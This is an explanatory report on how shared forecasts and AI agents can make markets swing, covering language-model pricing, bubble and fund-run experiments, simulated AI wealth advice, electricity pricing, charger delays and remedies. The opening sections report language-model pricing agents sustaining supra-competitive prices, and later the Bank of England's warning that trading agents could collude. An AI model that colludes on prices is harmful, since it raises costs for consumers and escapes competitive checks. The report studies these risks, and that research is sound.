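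In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that whether competing language models kept prices high depended on the agents' setup. Agents that chose one price every period, after seeing the full recent record, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents received a summary of their own profits and only occasionally updated their probabilities of choosing each price. These agents moved towards competitive prices because failed attempts at a high price made them less likely to try one again.

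Prices could keep moving in markets that mixed the two kinds of agent. One agent held a high price, and the other, which couldn't see that price, learned how high it could price and still win the sale. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win some customers, then returned to its high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". As in an Edgeworth cycle, one seller undercuts and the other resets, but both prices can stay well above cost throughout.

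Agents may also reach high prices without threatening to punish a price cut. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, randomly assigned pricing agents either to keep one rival or to change rivals repeatedly. Each agent had a small language model attached, but it set its prices by Q-learning, using a table of learned values. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Prices rose even when agents could not see their rival's price and so could not respond to a cut.

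One possible reason is that the two agents learn from the same run of prices. When one tries a high price and profits from it, the other also earns more from whatever it was doing, and both raise the value they assign to their current behaviour. Arslan and colleagues tested this account's predictions, and only about half came out in the expected direction. Their exploratory tests with language models were also mixed. Two Qwen2.5 models showed the effect when the rival's price was hidden, while Mistral and OLMo-2 models charged high prices whether or not they kept the same rival.

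### Lessons for shared forecasts

The bookselling incident applies most directly to shared forecasts, because its stability depended on the product of the responses around a loop. Neither seller could have found the danger by inspecting only its own rule. For a shared forecast, the corresponding check is the slope ratio, or its equivalent outside the cobweb model. The forecast's supplier is better placed to make this check than either bookseller was, since it knows who its customers are and may be able to see how they respond.

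In the flash crash, the sell program used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb, but its own sales were adding to that volume. A forecasting program that uses orders to estimate demand could make the same mistake if its customers place extra orders because of its forecasts. More data would not help unless the program could separate the demand its forecasts had caused from the rest.

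Prices on a platform full of pricing software can swing because sellers undercut one another, as in Edgeworth cycles, rather than because their forecasts are bad. Giving every seller a better forecast would not stop the undercutting. A long run of small price cuts followed by one large rise suggests rivalry, as does a cycle that speeds up when sellers respond to one another faster but production takes as long as before.

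These incidents are little evidence of how often shared forecasts make markets swing. People noticed the book because it was priced at $23.7 million, and the penny sales because shops lost their stock overnight. A forecast that moved prices 5% too high one season and 5% too low the next would attract much less attention. The swing would also be harder to trace to its cause, since no single price would look absurd.

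Feedback can also change direction when a forecast's users set prices themselves. Hillenbrand and colleagues mention predictive pricing engines, which use large outside datasets to recommend prices for goods such as rented housing and petrol. When pig farmers share a price forecast that is too high, the resulting glut soon exposes the error. But if landlords all charge the rent in a shared forecast that is too high, the rents they record will match the forecast. The error would show up only in empty flats, which are missing from the data if a model is trained on signed leases alone.

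## Could AI agents in financial markets move together?

Investors who buy a share because they expect its price to rise help to push the price up, much as landlords who all charge the rent in a shared forecast make that forecast come true. AI agents that share a forecast are therefore unlikely to make share prices alternate between high and low, as pork prices do in the cobweb model. They are more likely to push a price a long way up together, or to sell together once the forecast turns downward.

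### Forecasting the resale price

In a standard laboratory version of such a market,

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05.

The 3 is the dividend a share pays each period, and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest on cash. The equilibrium price is 60, because a dividend of 3 is 5% of 60. Economists call this price the share's fundamental value.

Heemeijer and colleagues used the same numbers in their positive-feedback market, where prices drifted in slow waves. Their participants forecast the current price, but here each forecaster has to predict the next price before seeing the current one. People who buy shares to resell them are in a similar position. Forecasting this extra step ahead makes trend-following far more dangerous.

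Suppose the price has risen from 60 to 62 and everyone extends the rise in a straight line. If they forecast one period ahead, they expect 64, and the price rises to 63.8 and then oscillates slowly, with swings that gradually shrink. If they forecast two periods ahead, they expect 66, and the price over the next seven periods is 65.7, 72.5, 84.9, 107.2, 147.6, 220.3 and 351.0.

### Fifteen models in one market

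In *Machine Spirits*, Maxime Saxena and four colleagues tested 15 language models in this market. Each run had six agents and lasted 50 periods. Agents earned points for accurate forecasts and nothing if they missed the price by 7 or more. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table shows some of the markets in which all six agents used the same model, next to the human groups from a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues.

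| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods to lose half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 | – | – |
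| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Seven others avoided them but made biased forecasts, and three kept the price at or very near 60. OLMO-Think's bubbles grew about as large as the rules allowed, since forecasts could not exceed 1,000, which kept the price below about 955.

A model needs some skill to produce a bubble. Qwen3-14B produced one in every run with reasoning on and in none with it off, apparently because without reasoning it didn't extrapolate steeply enough. The three steadiest models were capable enough to work out the fundamental value and use it as their forecast.

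That was easier than it would be with a real share, because the instructions gave the dividend and the interest rate, and an agent only had to divide 3 by 0.05. The steadiest models may also have remembered the answer. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the 2008 experiment from its instructions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third steady model, could guess its main result. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because o3 also recognised the experiment and still formed a bubble every time.

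The bubbles contradict the earlier result in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), where agents stayed closer to fundamental value than people did and produced no large bubbles. That result may hold for the models tested there, but it does not hold for language models in general.

### When models meet trend-followers

Mixing different models may not make a market steadier. The researchers filled a market with one agent from each of six models. When all the agents in a market used the same model, two of the six models always produced bubbles and the other four never did. The mixed market formed a bubble in 26 of 50 runs, compared with the one in three expected if one of the six models had been picked at random and given to every agent. In six of the 50 runs, the bubble came after about 25 fairly calm periods.

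Part of the reason is that the steady models became less steady when the researchers put a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting the fundamental value of 60, earned nothing as the price climbed away from it, and switched to following the trend. This was sensible, since the fundamental value is a poor forecast when five other agents are forecasting several hundred.

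The two models switched in different ways. GPT-5 Mini blended the fundamental value with the trend before dropping the fundamental value, and bubbles took longer to form than in a market of six Qwen agents (9.2 periods instead of 6.6). Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast. It forecast best, earning 536 points per period compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini and 388 for the Qwen agents around it, but it made the market less stable because the bubbles became sharper. They took 6.1 periods to form and another 5.9 to lose half their height, compared with 6.6 and 8.6 in the all-Qwen market.

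Both findings have limits. The researchers tried only one six-model mixture, and markets with five Qwen agents formed bubbles whichever model was the sixth agent. Agents also could not bet against a bubble. An agent that thought the share was overpriced could lower the price only through its forecast, which made up one-sixth of the average, whereas a real investor with enough money could sell heavily.

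### Copying others and reading the same news

Herding, in economists' narrow sense, means ignoring your own information to copy what others have done. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models for herding at the US Federal Reserve. They repeated on the models an experiment that had earlier been run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. They used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged the results.

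The models followed their private clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They ignored the clue and traded on the trading history instead in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when the models did this, they traded against the crowd. With extra guidance on maximising profit, the models took more account of other traders when doing so was profitable, but still tended not to follow them.

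Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. But each trader in their study had a different clue. Suppose seven of ten clues point up and three point down. Agents that trust their own clues then place seven buy orders and three sell orders. If all ten agents instead read the same news report, and it points up, they place ten buy orders. None of them has herded in this sense, because each still trusts its own information. Hansen and Lee say they did not study what happens when many investors rely on similar models.

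In a side experiment, the researchers found that labelling good news green and bad news red made little difference, but when they swapped the colours, the models made very few rational choices. People connect red with danger, and the models evidently learned this association in training. Agents that act independently can therefore still misread the same signal in the same way.

### Runs on a fund

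An investment fund can suffer something like a bank run. When many investors withdraw at once, the fund has to sell assets cheaply, and those who stay bear much of the loss. Everyone should withdraw if the fund's investments are bad enough and stay if they are good enough. In between, each investor should do what the others do.

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave this decision to stay or withdraw to language models and to Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from their own results. When neither choice was clearly better, the Q-learning agents coordinated on a sharp cut-off, below which they all withdrew and above which they all stayed. The language models had identical prompts but formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so only some of them withdrew.

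The Q-learning agents withdrew far too often once the investment could default. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". Suppose staying pays 1.2 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, while withdrawing always pays 1. Staying pays more on average, 1.08. But an agent that stays twice and sees one default has earned an average of only 0.6, so it switches to withdrawing and rarely stays again to find out that it was unlucky. A default hits every investor in the fund at once, so they can all wrongly learn to withdraw at the same time. The language models calculated the average return and were largely unaffected.

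Giving the language models slightly different private information made them behave more alike. Each model could then use its own signal to infer what the others had probably seen, and they coordinated around the cut-off that theory predicts. So neither identical prompts nor identical information guarantees identical behaviour. Behaviour also depends on whether the information is enough to determine what to do.

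### Selling on the same signal

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI wealth advice. Each client has an agent that forms views on 20 American shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Share prices in the simulation depend on real returns from 1990 to 2022 and on the agents' trades. In the main case, agents manage 5% of the market.

The agents' views are far from independent. Kohli used the market shares of AI chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of usage, which makes the chance that two agents share a provider 0.66. Kohli also assumed that 48% of the variation in models' views is common to all providers and that 40% of the variation in each agent's view comes from the client's own circumstances. The correlation between two agents' views is then

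(1 − 0.4) × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

By the earlier variance formula, a very large crowd with that correlation acts like 1/0.49, or about 2.0, independent decision-makers. With countless small providers, the number would rise only to 3.5. The answer depends on the 40% figure, for which Kohli cites no measurement. It would be 1.5 at 20% and about 6 at 80%.

In the simulation, the two decision-makers mostly don't swing the whole market, because their views are largely about which shares to own. An agent that likes one share sells others to buy it, so shared views crowd agents into the same few shares and leave the overall index little changed.

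Automatic risk rules cause most of the fall in the index. Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts a client's shareholdings when prices swing too much. If measured volatility is twice the target, the agent halves the holding. Three in ten agents have a drawdown rule, which halves the holding once the client has lost 15% from a peak. All the agents estimate volatility from the same prices with the same formula, so many of them sell at about the same time.

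Kohli measured tail selling, the five-day fall in the index that agents' own trades cause in the worst 1% of cases. It was about 1.4% in the main case and 2.2% when agents managed 15% of the market. Even at that share, ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% a year, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk of these falls.

| Change to the agents | Effect on tail selling |
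|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No change (±5%) |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3%) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6%) |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% (±6%) |
| A cap on agents' trading in heavy selling | −35% (±4%) |
| Spread trades, varied settings and the cap | −63% (±4%) |

The 63% reduction had no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings across agents helped most with volatility targets, because slower trading doesn't change the volatility that every agent sees, while slower trading helped more with drawdown rules, which sell a large block at once.

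The agents could also be reacting to one another's sales. If every 1% fall in price causes enough selling to lower prices by a further κ%, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times the original, or five times at a κ of 0.8. Kohli estimated κ in a deliberately harsh version of the simulation, in which every agent had a risk rule and prices moved in proportion to the agents' trades. κ reached only 0.06, which would add about 6% to the original fall. So in this simulation, agents sell together mainly because they react to the same fall, and only slightly because of one another's sales.

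### How much of this did the model assume?

Kohli's result that provider diversity has no effect is partly built into the simulation's design. The simulated agents follow formulas rather than using language models, and the risk rule is separate from the provider, so an agent that changes provider keeps the same rule. A real agent might let its language model decide when to leave the market, in which case changing the model could change when the agent sells.

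Kohli's own test of false information supports the same conclusion. Five days of false pessimism in one provider's model lowered the index by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false information reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers. Spreading agents across more providers therefore limits the damage from one provider's mistake, although it also creates more chances for a mistake to occur.

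The simulation also leaves out investors who would buy after the agents' selling lowered share prices, and investors who would anticipate that selling and sell first. These omissions matter for Kohli's most striking result, a replay of the 2020 crash in which agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, from about 40% to 48%. In a replay of 2008, the agents made the fall slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

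The effect of the agents' speed is also uncertain. Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser, using the same views but reviewing each client only once a month, on staggered days. In the main case, the AI agents' tail selling was 1.8 times as large, give or take 0.8, so the true ratio could be close to 1.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to "the same prompts or triggers". Her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), describes no episode in which AI agents sold together, and it cites a practitioners' review which found that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Breeden added that this could change quickly, and that the danger would grow if agents drifted from their original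 goals, citing work on misalignment by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had raised the subject two years earlier in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Hall was concerned that algorithms trading on estimates of value could make markets "brittle and highly correlated", and that those trading on other people's orders could learn to amplify shocks, according to Global Trading's report of the same title. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons).

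By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control groups of agents. The report's summary links these incidents mainly to cyber and operational risks. Its example of joint selling involves hedge funds, whose sales contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. Many such funds follow similar strategies in several countries.

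The Bank's concern about AI agents trading together is therefore based on reasoning, experience with other traders and how fast the technology is improving. These are reasonable grounds for a warning, since a regulator who waited for an AI-driven crash would be too late to prevent it, but they do not show how likely such a crash is.

### Shared models or shared triggers?

The danger Breeden warns of arises only if agents receive the same trigger and respond to it in the same way. People who worry most about shared models stress the similar response. Kohli cites a mathematical paper in which Nagaraj and Lee argue that investors cannot diversify away the risk from shared foundation models. But Kohli thinks regulators should worry more about the rules that determine when agents sell.

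The crash of October 1987 supports Kohli's view of sudden market-wide selling. Investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold as prices fell, and this selling added to the crash. A common rule and a common fall in prices were enough to make them sell together, without any AI model.

For bubbles, the choice of model matters much more. Every market in *Machine Spirits* used the same instructions and price equation, yet six copies of Qwen3-14B always produced a bubble and six copies of Gemini-3-Flash never did. A market where all agents share one model can therefore be steadier than a mixed one, if it is the right model. The mixed markets also show that different models can come to move together because they all see the same prices.

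In the fund experiment, language models that saw the same facts disagreed when those facts left the right choice open. A volatility target dictates the choice, so every agent that has one sells when volatility rises above it. This suggests that shared triggers are the more immediate danger where agents carry out fixed rules, as many funds already do. If firms let language models decide when to sell, triggers would become harder to separate from the models' own judgment, because the models would decide what counts as a trigger.

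An experiment could separate the two by giving different models the same risk rule, and copies of one model different rules. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) are building a simulated market that could be used for such a test. In the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models manage portfolios. The BIS plans to compare them with rule-based agents and study what makes their behaviour correlated. The project was still under way in June 2026.

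## What reduces the swings, and at what cost?

A remedy that reduces swings in one market can have no effect in another or make them worse. Slower updating, for example, helps when forecasts overshoot but does harm when they already lag behind the market. Anyone who runs a shared forecast therefore needs to know how strongly the market responds to it before changing anything.

### Measuring the feedback

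Suppose a company publishes a weekly price forecast that every producer in a market follows. Estimating g by comparing its past forecasts with actual prices gives the wrong answer if the company can foresee some shocks. If the record contained many episodes like the earlier pig disease, when farmers rightly expected a higher price, prices would rise with forecasts. That would look like positive feedback even in a cobweb.

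A small experiment avoids this problem. Each week the company tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower its published forecast by 1. The coin toss is unrelated to disease or feed costs, so on average any difference in price between the two kinds of week comes from the forecast. If prices average 97 after raised forecasts and 103 after lowered ones, a difference of 2 in the forecast has moved the price by 6, so g is 3.

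If other factors move weekly prices with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of this estimate after 100 weeks is 0.5, so g probably lies between 2 and 4. A company that forecasts hourly could collect 100 results in about four days, but collecting that many in pig farming would take decades. One drawback of the experiment is that each toss moves the market by 3, up or down. Customers may also object to deliberately altered forecasts.

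The updating weight is easier to find. If the forecast was 110, the price came out at 70 and the next forecast is 94, the company has lowered its forecast by 16 after an error of 40, so the weight is 16/40, or 0.4. By Nerlove's condition, the market is stable with g at 3 but would no longer be stable if g rose to 4. The table shows what the company would notice if producers began to respond more strongly.

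| g | Multiplier | Forecast deviation left after five weeks | Price variance, compared with the shocks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.03% | 1.7 times |
| 3 | −0.6 | 8% | 3.3 times |
| 3.75 | −0.9 | 59% | 12.8 times |
| 4 | −1 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The market remains stable as g rises from 3 to 3.75, but the price variance almost quadruples and shocks take much longer to die out. The forecast errors also alternate more regularly between too high and too low.

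If prices recover slowly but stay on the same side of equilibrium, the weight is too low and the company should update faster.

### Electricity at the wholesale price

Electricity is a good place to look for cobweb cycles because prices can change every few minutes and software can respond automatically. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) examines what could happen if households paid the wholesale price as it changed. In much of the United States, the grid operator sets a new wholesale price every five minutes, knowing what generators charge but not how households will respond. In the simplest version of the model, the operator predicts that demand will be the same as in the last interval and sets the price at the cost of generating the last unit needed to meet it.

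After a high price, households use less. The operator then predicts low demand and sets a low price, and households turn everything back on. In a market with straight supply and demand lines, this gives

new price deviation = −(slope of demand / slope of supply) × last price deviation.

The ratio is the inverse of g, because in this market demand at the last price determines the next price, as supply does in the pork market. Buyers who hardly react to price therefore keep this market steady, although they make the pork market unstable.

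If a price rise of 1 adds 40 megawatts of generation and cuts household use by 50 megawatts, demand responds 1.25 times as strongly as supply. A price 10 above equilibrium then leads to one 12.5 below, then 15.6 above, then 19.5 below, all within a quarter of an hour.

For curved supply and demand, Roozbehani and colleagues use elasticities instead of slopes. They prove that prices settle from any starting point if the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity stays below 1 at every price. Some markets that fail this test settle anyway. They also derive a ceiling on volatility proportional to 1/(1 − the highest ratio). Raising the highest ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the ceiling five times as high, though actual volatility could stay well below it.

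In a simulated day where nearly all demand responded to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another, where unresponsive demand was 70% of its original size, it was 2.3 times as high. The two simulations also used different cost curves, but volatility still rose with the responsive share in a further set that varied only the demand side. The researchers chose the demand curves in all of these simulations, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how close any real grid is to the limit.

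Keeping most households on a fixed price would remove the danger, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of real-time pricing, which is to get people to use less at peak times. Roozbehani and colleagues add that responsive demand may be worth having when supply is unpredictable.

### Better predictions for the grid operator

The operator could instead predict demand from a weighted mix of several past intervals. In the simulations, this calmed small swings at ratios up to about 3, but above about 1.05 it failed to bring the market back from some starting points. Such a rule might work for months and then fail after a power station broke down.

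The operator in the example above could also change the price more slowly. If it moves the price only 40% of the way to its new target, the multiplier changes from −1.25 to 1 − 0.4 × 2.25, or 0.1. But when a power station fails, the price should jump at once. If it rises gradually, households save too little electricity, and the operator has to pay for reserve generators in the meantime.

The operator can avoid most of this delay by allowing for its own effect. It starts from the last interval's demand and works out how much households would use at each price it might announce. To do so, it needs an estimate of how many megawatts they save when the price rises by 1. With the true figure at 50, the multiplier is

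(estimate − 50)/(40 + estimate).

| Estimated response (megawatts) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 (demand will repeat itself) | −1.25 |
| 5 | −1 |
| 25 | −0.38 |
| 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.36 |

This market still settles within a few intervals when the estimated response is half or double the true one. A rough estimate is therefore enough, which makes the coin-toss experiment worth running. The estimate needs updating as households buy batteries and electric cars. Roozbehani and colleagues ask how much it would be worth to have consumers report their flexible and inflexible use in real time, and expect that collecting these reports could be expensive.

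### Making car chargers wait

Devices can also strain a grid by switching on in the same second, whatever the price does afterwards. To prevent this, Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time before they start charging or change speed. The wait is up to 10 minutes by default, and chargers must support waits of up to 30. The owner can cancel the wait, and it does not apply when the charger is providing a fast balancing service to the grid or when something else has already applied a similar delay.

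The UK government explained in 2021 that the delay was needed because large numbers of chargers switching on or off together could make the grid unstable, particularly as power returns after a cut. People who responded to the consultation worried about inconvenience, so the default delay is 10 minutes and drivers can override it. The government expected that it might have to lengthen the delay as electric cars became more common.

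If 100,000 chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, switch on at the same signal, demand jumps by 700 megawatts. If their start times are spread evenly over 10 minutes, demand grows by 70 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to follow. The delay slows the rise but does not lower the peak, which is still 700 megawatts. The chargers must also wait for different lengths of time, because if they all waited exactly 10 minutes, they would still switch on together.

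Random waiting could also damp a price cycle, although the government did not introduce it for that purpose. With half-hourly prices and an average wait of five minutes, a sixth of the response to each price comes in the next half-hour. In the straight-line electricity model, this delay raises the highest stable slope ratio from 1 to 1.5. If half the response came in the next half-hour, the limit would be 2.

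Nobody has shown how much the British rule helps the grid. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024), based on research in the rule's first year or so, called use of the delay "immature" and did not cover effects on the grid. It found that drivers were more likely to ignore their charger's smart features than to override them. That may not be a problem for the delay, which stays on by default when drivers ignore it.

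The government reported in a consultation document for its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) that some companies had read the override as permission to switch the delay off permanently. It proposed limiting each override to a single event and extending the delay to electric heating and home batteries. It also wanted devices to resume at random times after a power cut, at first as guidance and from 2029 as a legal requirement.

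Manufacturers object to the extension. The *SSES ESA Consultation Response Covering Letter*, from the trade body BEAMA, argues that heating is likely to be on all the time, so constant delays would make homes less comfortable. BEAMA wants random delays only where there is a genuine risk of devices switching together. Its members would have to pay to redesign products, but the point about comfort is fair. Delays matter less for car charging, because a car that starts at 1.10am instead of 1am is usually still full by morning.

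Under the same proposals, devices would skip the random delay when following instructions from a load controller, a company that manages many appliances. This exemption makes sense if the company staggers its own instructions, but otherwise one command could switch every appliance it manages at once. The UK government has since decided to require load controllers to hold a licence from March 2028, subject to Parliament's approval.

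### Queues and roads

Computer engineers met the same problem in data centres, where programs called dispatchers send each incoming request to one of many servers. Choosing the server with the shortest queue works well if the dispatchers know the current queue lengths. But reports take time to arrive, and until the next one every dispatcher sends its work to the same server. *Practical Load Balancing for Content Requests in Peer-to-Peer Networks* recounts that the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher called this "herd behavior". According to *PSP* (2026), information a few microseconds old can set off lasting oscillations in today's fast networks.

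Suppose ten servers can each handle 10 requests a second, 80 requests arrive every second, and servers report their queues once a second. If all dispatchers choose the shortest reported queue, one server receives all 80 requests and needs eight seconds to clear them. If each request instead goes to the shorter of two queues picked at random, the server with the shortest queue is in the pair only a fifth of the time and receives about 16 requests. It falls slightly behind, so other servers have shorter queues at the next report. The drawback is that a request can wait while another server is idle.

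Giving dispatchers more information can make the swings worse. *Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2021) describes how dispatchers with highly correlated information all pick the same few servers, and reports that Netflix uses limited information about queues to avoid this herding. Netflix can see its own performance data, so its choice is decent evidence that the remedy works, though it doesn't show how large the effect is.

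*Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) cites research by Dong and colleagues on emergency departments that told patients the average waiting time over the past few hours. Waits oscillated between hospitals in the same region, possibly because of the announcements. Averaging steadied the pork market because highs and lows cancelled out, but in emergency departments it mainly makes the information older. Patients who choose a hospital because it was quiet at noon may all arrive at three and crowd it.

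Road traffic has a similar limit. In the two-road model of *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), drivers choose the road that was recently faster. Once the travel times they see are older than a critical age, the swings between the roads grow until traffic jams. Blurring the information or showing it to only some drivers prevents this. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) also finds oscillations when most drivers use routing apps, and proposes limiting how fast drivers react to congestion. It illustrates its model with highway sensor data, but neither paper reports a trial of its remedy on real roads. A routing company would also have little reason to volunteer for a trial, since drivers may switch to a rival that shows them everything.

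### Contracts, price limits and pauses

Forward contracts fix a price before production starts, so producers no longer have to forecast it. If g is 1.5 and a share c of output is under contract at the equilibrium price, the multiplier is −1.5 × (1 − c), and the market settles once more than a third of output is covered. But if buyers and sellers copy last year's market price into the contract, they reproduce naive expectations. Contracts also bind both sides when conditions change, so one of them will regret signing. Hayes and Schmitz found only weak evidence that a futures market helped to end the American hog cycle.

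Price limits cap the size of the swing without changing g. Suppose the government promises to keep the price between 95 and 105 in the earlier pig market, where g is 1.25. After a year at 105, naive farmers raise 6,250 more pigs than normal. Buyers take only 5,000 of the extra pigs at 95, so the government has to buy and freeze the other 1,250. The next year, farmers expect a price of 95 and raise too few pigs. Pork runs short by the same amount at 105, and the government sells its stock. The price keeps alternating between 95 and 105 for as long as the scheme lasts. If demand grew until the equilibrium price was 110, the limit of 105 would cause a shortage every year and the government would soon run out of frozen pork.

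Trading pauses suit markets where buyers are temporarily scarce, as in the flash crash, when buyers returned after a five-second pause. But a pause prevents people who need to sell from doing so, and those who see one coming may rush to sell before it starts. In pig farming a pause would achieve nothing, because the pigs are already growing, and a grid operator cannot pause, because supply has to match demand at every moment.

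### The remedies side by side

The table applies the remedies to one cobweb market with naive producers and g = 1.5. The middle column gives the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each period, ignoring its direction.

| Change | Factor per period | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – |
| Forecasts updated with a weight of 0.2 | 0.5 | Slow to follow a real change |
| Half the producers respond one period late | 0.87 | They act on old news |
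| Half follow a forecast that allows for its own effect | 0.43 | Somebody has to know g and the size of the audience |
| Half the output under contract at the equilibrium price | 0.75 | Contracts bind when conditions change |
| Independent errors in each producer's forecast | 1.5 | Less accurate forecasts for some |
| Price limits | 1.5, up to the limits | Surpluses, shortages and storage |

Forecasts that account for their own effect work best here and involve the smallest trade-off, provided the forecaster can measure the response. If the response can't be measured, slower updating is safer because it requires only a rough upper limit on g. Random delays require almost no knowledge of the market, so they are attractive for cheap devices that can't be adjusted individually.

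### When a remedy backfires

Forecasts with independent errors remove the noise that a shared error adds, but they leave the factor at 1.5. If farms buy from ten companies that each start from last year's price and add their own error, the average forecast is still close to last year's price, so the swing keeps growing by half each year. To reduce it, the farms would need forecasts that respond differently to the same price. Similarly, in Kohli's simulation, it was varied risk rules rather than extra providers that reduced joint selling.

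A rule meant to limit simultaneous demand can also cause it. British chargers must come with default charging hours outside the evening peak, which relieves the grid at that time. But if many drivers keep the same default or have the same cheap night rate, their cars are all scheduled to start at the same moment. The random delay spreads the starts over 10 minutes, but the cars then charge together for hours, so the peak may just move to the night.

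Extra checks can make the swings worse by adding delay. In the earlier example of the company with g at 3 and an updating weight of 0.4, forecast deviations shrink by 40% a week. If a person must review each week's prices before the model uses them, every correction arrives a week late. Starting from two forecasts of 110, the next ones are then 94, 78, 87.6 and 122.8, and the swings grow by about 26% a week. The delay halves the highest safe updating weight, from 0.5 to 0.25. The company can keep its reviewer if it also lowers the weight to, say, 0.15.
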